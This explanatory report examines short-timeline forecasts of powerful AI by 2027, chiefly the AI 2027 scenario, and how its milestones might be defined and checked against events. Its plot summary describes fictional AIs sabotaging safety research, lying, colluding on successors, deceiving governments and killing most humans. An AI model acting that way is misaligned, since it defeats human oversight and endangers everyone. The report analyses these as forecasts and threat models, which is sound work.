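# Powerful AI by 2027: short-timeline scenarios and how to test them against events

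## What the short-timeline scenarios say

A short-timeline scenario is a story, with dates for its events, in which AI becomes able to do most expert intellectual work, including AI research, within a few years of when the story was written. A "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. People with short timelines expect this within years, while others expect it to take decades. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "powerful AI" for AI that matches or exceeds top human experts across most intellectual work. Others call something close to it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The best-known short-timeline scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, almost everyone is killed. This report is current as of December 2026, just before 2027, the key year in these scenarios.

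### Models, compute and automated research

The AI systems in the scenarios are developed from large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It reads a task, takes a step such as opening a file or running a program, looks at the result, and continues until it finishes or gets stuck.

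Training compute is the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. Better algorithms also produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so forecasters multiply the gains from compute and algorithms to get the growth in "effective compute". They measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, uses its benchmark to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

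AI could automate some parts of AI research before others. Researchers have to write the code for experiments, run them on scarce chips, and decide which experiments are worth running, a skill Kokotajlo and colleagues call "research taste". An AI that does all the coding still leaves the other two jobs. So a company whose programmers work ten times faster will not necessarily make discoveries ten times faster, and much of the disagreement about 2027 is about how much smaller the speedup in discoveries would be.

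### Three texts before AI 2027

The method behind *AI 2027* goes back to August 2021, when Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on future histories. He wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year. He complained that most stories start from an ending and work backwards. Writing forwards made him ask at every step what would really happen, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future".

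In *What 2026 looks like*, large companies replace GPT-3 in 2022 with models that also learn from images, and people pay for chatbots mostly because they are fun. Hype peaks in 2023 and falls in 2024, while China and the United States fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. By 2025 developers care more about running models for longer before they answer than about making them bigger. In 2026 AI assistants finally do many kinds of paid work, though world economic growth has not sped up. Daniel Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia" but published only the part up to 2026. He said that anyone who held its errors against him should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had come closer. One copy of the post is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*.

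Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is an argument with hardly any scenes. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024, in his telling because he sought outside comments on a safety document (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). Two months later he published his estimate of when AGI would arrive, which he reached by counting orders of magnitude. He estimated that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that algorithms improve by about another half, which together make a factor of ten a year, or ten thousand over four years. The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from roughly the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. Including the gains from turning chatbots into agents, which he called "unhobbling", he projected a second jump of that size by 2027.

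In the chapter that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and said that believing this takes only "straight lines on a graph". Those lines measure inputs, and he translates inputs into ability by comparing models with schoolchildren, which is much less precise. He also argued that hundreds of millions of AIs doing this research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that the American government would have some form of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028. He never said what probability he meant by "strikingly plausible". The New Atlantis reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay.

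Anthropic's statement is far shorter. In March 2025, in recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the company wrote that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes the passage but found no probability to go with the date. Some of the company's wording ("we expect") suggests more than 50%, while other wording ("could") suggests perhaps 25%. The analysis settles on about 50% as the fairest reading of Anthropic's confidence, and its own estimate is around 6%. It also found that Anthropic had given almost nothing to check before the date, apart from some predictions about the share of code that AI would write. It therefore constructs the intermediate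 steps by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

### The story of AI 2027

*AI 2027* was meant to provide steps to borrow. Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, described how it came about in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 piece, which Alexander thought had turned out mostly right. Kokotajlo left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, who worked on computing hardware and security. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team again worked forwards, one period at a time, then scrapped the result and started over. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

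They also published quantitative forecasts of timelines and takeoff (the stretch from full automation of AI coding or research to superintelligence). In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said these forecasts did not produce the story's dates, which would have taken a lot of rewriting to move to 2028 or 2029. He said the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but the two forecasts served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

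The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2025 the first agents reach the public, and they stumble. They look impressive in chosen examples, bungle ordinary tasks, and cost hundreds of dollars a month at their best. Even here Kokotajlo and colleagues committed themselves to figures, such as a score of 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores 70%. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on datacentres that draw 2 gigawatts, and its new sites will soon let it train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. (The authors call this a thousand times GPT-4's compute. By their own figures it is 500 times.)

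In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain prioritizes building models that can help with AI research. In early 2026, Agent-1 lets the company make algorithmic progress 50% faster than its people would alone, though it still behaves like a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts pooling its companies' research in mid-2026. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has released a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much as the original. Junior programmers struggle to find work, share prices have risen 30% that year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

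Up to this point, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends. From January 2027, AI's own contribution to research speeds progress beyond those trends, and AI 2027 warns that its forecasts become substantially more uncertain. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress that month. In February, Chinese spies steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the race between the US and China tightens. In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which includes a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which provide as much labour as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as with humans alone, because more coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research slow it down.

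The March date comes from extrapolating METR's time horizon, using a method included in Manuel's repost of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum. The scenario starts from a horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success, with a doubling time of four months, and makes each doubling 15% easier than the one before. It puts the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at a little over one year. Going from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 4,000-fold increase, or about twelve doublings. At a constant four months each, these would take four years and end in the spring of 2029. If "15% easier" means that each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, they would take about 23 months from April 2025 and end in March 2027, two years earlier.

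After March the research multiplier climbs quickly. It compares OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what the same company would achieve without AI help.

| Date in the story | Leading system | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

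These multipliers account for the time that experiments take, so they measure more than faster coding. They exclude progress from additional chips, which the authors estimate is about half of the normal total. The tenfold multiplier in June therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheap version of Agent-3 to the public. In the scenario's milestone table, AI surpasses the best humans at every part of AI research in August, is far ahead of them by November, and reaches superintelligence in December, meaning that it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Agent-4, which arrives in September, runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. It is misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals other than the ones its makers wrote down. The company's safety researchers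 find signs, but no proof, that it is sabotaging their work. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story splits here into separate endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, largely because the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust. During 2028 the United States and China both build robot factories under AI direction, and by the end of that year they produce a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs then negotiate a deal between themselves, which the governments mistake for their own peace agreement. In mid-2030 the AIs, now merged into one system, kill almost all humans with biological weapons.

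In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the private link between Agent-4's copies, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, which makes plotting easy to spot but limits it to speeding up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Superintelligence still arrives, but the American systems do what people want. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried for a while to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the alignment problem in two or three months, and had found none that seemed realistic. He added that they would all agree that nobody in the slowdown ending could be very confident of success.

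Some background details of *AI 2027* have already changed. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it, because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Whether a change like this counts against *AI 2027* depends on what sort of claim a scenario makes.

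### One story and a spread of dates

A scenario describes just one of the many futures over which a forecast spreads probability, and each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. Lifland gave the AIs' goals as an example. The scenario includes one specific set of goals, to which he would have assigned a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose, to use his figure, that some upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always takes the more likely branch will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The authors compromised by giving their most likely view on the large questions (the dates, whether the AIs are misaligned, how far the government steps in) and inventing particulars that they expected to be wrong. The large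 questions are therefore the best place to start when testing the scenario.

For dates, though, "most likely" can mean either the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the year by which the technology has an even chance of having arrived. The two are the same in a symmetrical distribution with one peak. Forecasts of a new technology usually have a long tail of later years, because it cannot arrive before today but may be delayed for decades, and this puts the median after the mode. Here is an invented distribution of that shape.

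| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 15% | 37% |
| 2029 | 14% | 51% |
| 2030 | 11% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 23% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

No single year is a more likely arrival date for powerful AI than 2027, but the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 is only 22%. The median is 2029. Someone with these beliefs could, without contradiction, write a story in which it arrives in 2027 and bet at even odds that it won't arrive by the end of that year.

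In April 2025, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing the scenario. They kept it set in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast. The copy of the scenario that Manuel posted gives the authors' medians for the superhuman coder as 2028 to 2030 and their modes as 2027 to 2028. Lifland's median for AGI, a later milestone, was around 2031.

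They were also unsure of the pace after that point. In their scenario, AI goes from a competent research engineer to better than all humans at everything during 2027. They called that pace "roughly our median guess" but thought it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so progress that takes a year in the story could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

Few readers noticed that 2027 was the mode of the forecasts behind the scenario, not the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues are partly to blame. AI 2027 has the year in its title, and its front page calls the scenario their "best guess" and names predictive accuracy as the goal. On 22 November 2025 they added a note there to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. Press reports in January 2026 still described a "delayed"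 doomsday, as though they had forecast 2027 outright and were now backing away. Their forecasts did move after publication, but measuring that change from 2027 wrongly includes the gap that already existed between their mode and medians.

### The argument in four premises

Behind its plot of spies and committee votes, AI 2027 makes an argument that Aschenbrenner shares. Kokotajlo's 2021 story ends before the point where this argument begins, and Anthropic's statement gives only the conclusion. On AXRP, Lifland gave the argument in two steps. Coding could be fully automated by 2026 or early 2027, and AGI could follow within months or a year. Each step rests on more than one claim, and it helps to consider the claims separately.

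1. The trends in AI capability continue, at their recent pace or faster, until AI can do the coding that AI research requires.
2. AI that good at coding speeds up AI research as a whole, and not just the work of programmers.
3. The speed-up feeds on itself: faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again.
4. Nothing outside the laboratories stops the process, whether a shortage of chips, power or money, or a decision to slow down.

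The third premise shortens the timeline the most. Manuel's copy includes the authors' estimate for the step from the superhuman coder to an AI that surpasses human researchers. They thought it would take about three and a half years if only humans improved the software, but about four months with a research multiplier that starts at 5 and grows to 25 along the way. Diminishing returns counteract this speedup, since each improvement is harder to find than the last, and Lifland says the authors are very uncertain how the two balance.

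As for the fourth, much of the plot of *AI 2027* explains why nobody intervenes. The President's advisers warn him against nationalising the leading company, its rivals call for regulation too late, and fear of China outweighs the case for a pause. Money gets less attention. Lifland expects growth in chip spending and the number of researchers to slow sharply within a few years if AI has not automated a lot of work by then, and progress would slow as a result. This is also a reason for the lopsided distribution. If current trends lead to powerful AI at all, the years when spending grows fastest are a likely time for it, and after them the wait could be long.

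Four premises at 70% each have a 24% chance of all being true only if they are independent, and Lifland argues that at least some of them are not. If coding automation arrives within a year, it will have taken less compute and algorithmic progress than many people expected, and getting from there to superintelligence will probably take less as well. Early coding automation, the first premise, should therefore raise confidence in a fast takeoff.

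The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If the first fails, the superhuman coder does not arrive on schedule and every later step is delayed. If the first holds but the second fails, companies get extraordinary programming tools while AI advances at about the old rate. If the third fails, research speeds up once but does not keep accelerating, so getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes years. If only the fourth fails, a company could be able to build superintelligence but choose to wait, as OpenBrain does for a few months in the slowdown ending.

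## What would count as powerful AI having arrived

The first of those premises concerns AI that can do the coding for AI research. Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it has reached that point. For example, a model might write nearly all the code at a company whose engineers still spend their days telling it what to build. "AGI" is even vaguer, so the AI Futures Project mostly forecasts a series of narrower milestones.

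### From automated coding to superintelligence

The first milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more technical definition, which requires AI working alone to code as productively as the company's human coders would without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power. Without such a cap, a system could match the engineers by using chips that researchers need for experiments.

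The superhuman coder in AI 2027 had to do much more than an Automated Coder. It had to match a company with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best coder and working 30 times faster. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive earlier, so forecasts for the two aren't interchangeable. Outsiders might look for a collapse in engineer hiring, or for software that used to take years appearing within weeks. Both are weak evidence. Companies also stop hiring when money is short, for example.

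A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also decides which experiments to run, a job that an Automated Coder leaves to people. In the 2025 model, its research taste has to be as good as if every human researcher at the company were as skilled as the best one, and it may use only 1% of the company's compute for this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a SAR more loosely, as the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. A system with ordinary taste that runs enormous numbers of well-built experiments might meet this looser definition but not the 2025 one.

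The outward sign of a SAR would be a jump in how fast successive models improve, but the public would see this late if a company held its models back. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, extends the standard beyond AI research. It is at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called this useless without a definition of "virtually", because the last percent may be much harder than the one before it. The 2025 model sets the threshold at 95% of remote jobs in the United States, which a TED-AI could fully automate given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare. It needn't do them all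 at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half the country's AI computing power.

That still leaves one remote job in twenty. Lifland and colleagues now describe TED-AI as AI that can automate "all white-collar work", which leaves none, so the same system could meet one definition but not the other. If a company sold such a system, the public would be able to judge it well, because customers would soon find out which jobs it could do.

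Superintelligence is the last milestone, and the model defines it by a gap. The AI must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, again across 95% of remote jobs. To measure the distance, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing endless people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the AI's percentile among them. It then converts the percentile into *s*, the number of standard deviations above the median on a normal curve. The condition is

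*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)].

The median is zero, so *s*(AI) is three times *s*(best human). If the best human is one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be at 9.3, which on a normal curve is about one person in 10²⁰. The same rule, applied to AI research alone, defines a "superintelligent AI researcher", which the model places between the SAR and full superintelligence. No exam could measure ability as rare as one in 10²⁰, so observers would have to judge by results, such as technology that human specialists could not have produced.

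### A choice no company has to make

The preference in the definition of an Automated Coder is a stricter test than a benchmark. A company can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it would not sack its engineers over a good score. Without them, the AI has to do everything they did, including work that nobody thought to test. The comparison also settles how to weigh the AI's strengths against its weaknesses, because the manager cares only about the overall result.

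The comparison is flawed because no company would choose either arrangement. Here is how much software two invented companies would each produce in a month.

| | People alone | AI alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Company B | 100 | 40 | 1,000 |

Two hypothetical companies employ the same number of engineers, get a tenfold speed-up from AI and ship the same amount. Company A has an Automated Coder and Company B does not, because only Company A would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Company A would still be foolish to lay anyone off. An outsider who sees only what the companies ship could not tell which one has the Automated Coder.

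Reports of productivity don't show what AI can do alone either. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure compares people working with AI to people working without it. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) has better evidence about AI alone. It reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, relays METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This counts against Anthropic having a SAR, but the company could still have an Automated Coder, because the most important contributions may be ideas and not code.

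Insiders also have to guess how much AI helps their engineers. To measure what the engineers could do without AI, a company would have to take it away for months, and they would then be relearning old habits in a codebase that AI wrote. The engineers' own impressions are unreliable too. The AI Futures Project cites an earlier METR experiment in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them.

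Even reviewers with access to internal data can disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

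Outsiders may have to take the arrival of an Automated Coder or a SAR largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them out of a reasonable worry that the details could help other developers go faster.

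### Definitions from companies and forecasters

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described powerful AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His description, as Redwood Research quotes it, compares the AI with Nobel Prize winners. It also requires the AI to be able to use every tool available to a person working remotely, and to carry out by itself tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it should be able to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His examples of what the AI could do include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels.

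OpenAI has set two milestones. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026) it announced that it had reached the first, an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities, so such an intern need not be an Automated Coder. The second is an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI aims to have by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI describing it as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". This sounds like a SAR, but the phrase specifies neither a pace nor a human team for comparison. When Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI made the goals public in 2025, he warned that the company might be quite wrong about the dates.

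Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, takes the opposite approach and lists tests. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires one system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human) at the level of the old Loebner Silver Prize;
- score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths sections of the SAT from images of the pages;
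- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The site's question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must average 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The system must also control a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions.

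Anyone can check results like these, which is a great advantage over a company's private preferences. But a list of tests may have little to do with what people wanted to know. A system could meet the first list long before it could replace an engineer. The second list could stay unmet after AI had taken over AI research, because nobody had built a good enough robot hand.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a lower standard within each occupation than TED-AI's, which is the top expert, but it covers more occupations, and an AI that falls short in even one doesn't qualify. An AI that beat the best people in 98% of remote jobs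 but did very badly at the rest would be a TED-AI under the 2025 wording but not AGI under the Institute's definition.

### Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's prediction

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of Anthropic's prediction in late 2025, wanted to turn Amodei's description into something that could turn out false. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

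1. Advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human labour would.
2. Do virtually all the remote research work of any single company or laboratory, in most scientific fields.
3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

Greenblatt reads Anthropic's "early 2027" as the first third of the year but allows the first half. By his rule, the prediction has clearly failed if AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. He considers the first item the minimum and the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. He doesn't say how to judge the prediction if AI can do the first but clearly can't do the third.

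He didn't want to wait until July 2027, so he worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. He placed that capability at September 2027 in the AI 2027 story, and judged that real AI in October 2025 was level with the story's AI in June 2025. The story takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI. Anthropic's prediction left 17 months, so he compressed the story's timeline to about 60% of its length. The resulting schedule describes AI inside the leading company.

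| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not stated | Does virtually all AI research |
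| March 2027 | Not stated | Powerful AI |

His estimate of about 6% rested mainly on the trend in METR's time horizons, which pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks with 50% success by the end of 2026, far short of fully automating engineering. He also expected the last few missing skills to take a while, and thought powerful AI might come one to four years after automated engineering. A sudden breakthrough could change that, but he reckoned that one large enough to break the trend in software engineering comes only about once a decade. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that AI agents had gone from useless at software engineering to fairly good in 18 months, so another 18 might be enough. He guessed that December 2026 would look like the March 2026 row.

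The March row seems to have come true on time. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate the length of task that AI can complete inside a company. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. Half of that is at least eight hours, or one working day. The June row requires tasks of two working weeks, which means a horizon of 160 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so this test can't show whether the June row or any later row has come true.

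The later rows can be compared with the staff reports. The figure of 12 is more than double the fivefold speed-up in the September row, and staff had reported about half that figure for the earlier Mythos 5 model. However, Greenblatt meant that the company had to benefit as much as it would if its engineers did all their work, including meetings, five times faster, which is a stricter test than how productive people feel.

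A second clue is the rule of thumb in his analysis that engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its old pace. By his rule, that pace implies engineers working about ten times faster, which would be beyond the September row. The two figures match partly by luck, because METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

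So speed appears to be on Greenblatt's schedule or ahead of it, but there is much less evidence about autonomy. METR found that humans still control research at Anthropic, with AI mostly assisting them. No public evidence shows that any company has reached the December row. Even so, Greenblatt's own forecast looks too slow. He expected engineers to be 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that he expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

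### Hard cases from autumn 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score used a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it keeps in view. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that has context-management features OpenAI designed.

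The fair score for comparing Astra with its rivals is 62.7%. But the definition of TED-AI allows the system a large tech company's resources and three months of preparation, easily enough to cover a custom harness, so the score achieved with one counts under that definition. Neither score shows whether OpenAI could do without its engineers. OpenAI's statement that Astra had saturated the benchmark is consistent with the Foundation's statement that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

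The mathematical results are harder to dismiss. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says the result resolves a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says only that the problem "may finally have been resolved", and notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. In October OpenAI posted hundreds more solutions. As of late November, mathematicians might still need some time to confirm them, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

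The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has the strongest verification. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it carries the same prize. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal version of Claude made progress on a related question in August, and that Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a proof that he had produced with Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

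Such a check doesn't establish that the theorem at the top of the file is the famous one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Separate programs then checked the proof. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof in a joint announcement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes.

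Mathematicians are still working to understand the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the short version on 26 November. His 265-page account of the ideas is still incomplete. (Alpöge later said that the figure of 250,000 pages for a written proof, which several outlets reported, was a joke.) The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human fully understands the proof.

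This fully meets one of Amodei's examples, proving unsolved theorems. It is weaker evidence for a SAR, because Alpöge supplied at least some of the taste. He chose the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and Claude then worked out technical parts that he says he has not mastered. Lean also lets an AI check instantly and reliably whether it has succeeded. Most work has no such check, including choosing AI experiments and running an office.

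Ability in one kind of work can therefore be a poor guide to ability in another. In the same weeks as these proofs, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs remained "remarkably bad" at writing, which matters for Amodei's other example, the extremely good novels. (Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, disagreed and praised the prose of a new Google model.)

Suppose a system goes on public sale in mid-2027. Working alone, it codes as well as its maker's engineers would without AI. It does AI research on its own at half the speed of human researchers without AI, because it chooses poor experiments. It proves major theorems and passes the exam, conversation and video game tests on Metaculus's first list. But it loses track of routine office work that lasts more than a week, and it can't control a robot well enough to build the model car.

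| Definition | Met? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated research intern | Yes | It can do research tasks of a few days under direction |
| Automated Coder | Yes | AI alone matches the engineers alone |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Yes | It passes all four tests |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Its research is slower than that of people without AI |
| Greenblatt's first condition | No | Same reason |
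| Amodei's powerful AI | No | It can't be left with office work for weeks |
| TED-AI | No | Far more than 5% of remote jobs involve such work |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | Good professionals beat it in many occupations |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | No | It can't build the car |
| Superintelligence | No | It is not yet level with the best humans |

The order isn't fixed below the third row. If the maker fixed the system's office skills first, the system might satisfy the Institute's definition in most occupations while its research remained slow. If the maker fixed its choice of experiments first, the system would become a SAR but still could not manage a month of invoices. The second path matters much more to the argument behind AI 2027, because a SAR could do the research needed to fix the remaining weaknesses.

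## Do the capability trends lead to powerful AI by 2027

The first premise is that AI will keep improving until it can do the coding for AI research. People defend it in two ways. Aschenbrenner counts what goes into training a model, while the AI Futures Project relies more on METR's time horizons, which measure what trained models can do.

### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The gains from compute and algorithms multiply to give the gain in effective compute, so Aschenbrenner adds their orders of magnitude.

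| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

His best guess for the second total is about 5 orders of magnitude. He also uses round figures of half an order of magnitude a year from each source, which add up to only 4 over four years. That is less than the lowest estimate for the first jump, so a second jump of the same size requires somewhat faster growth than the steady trend.

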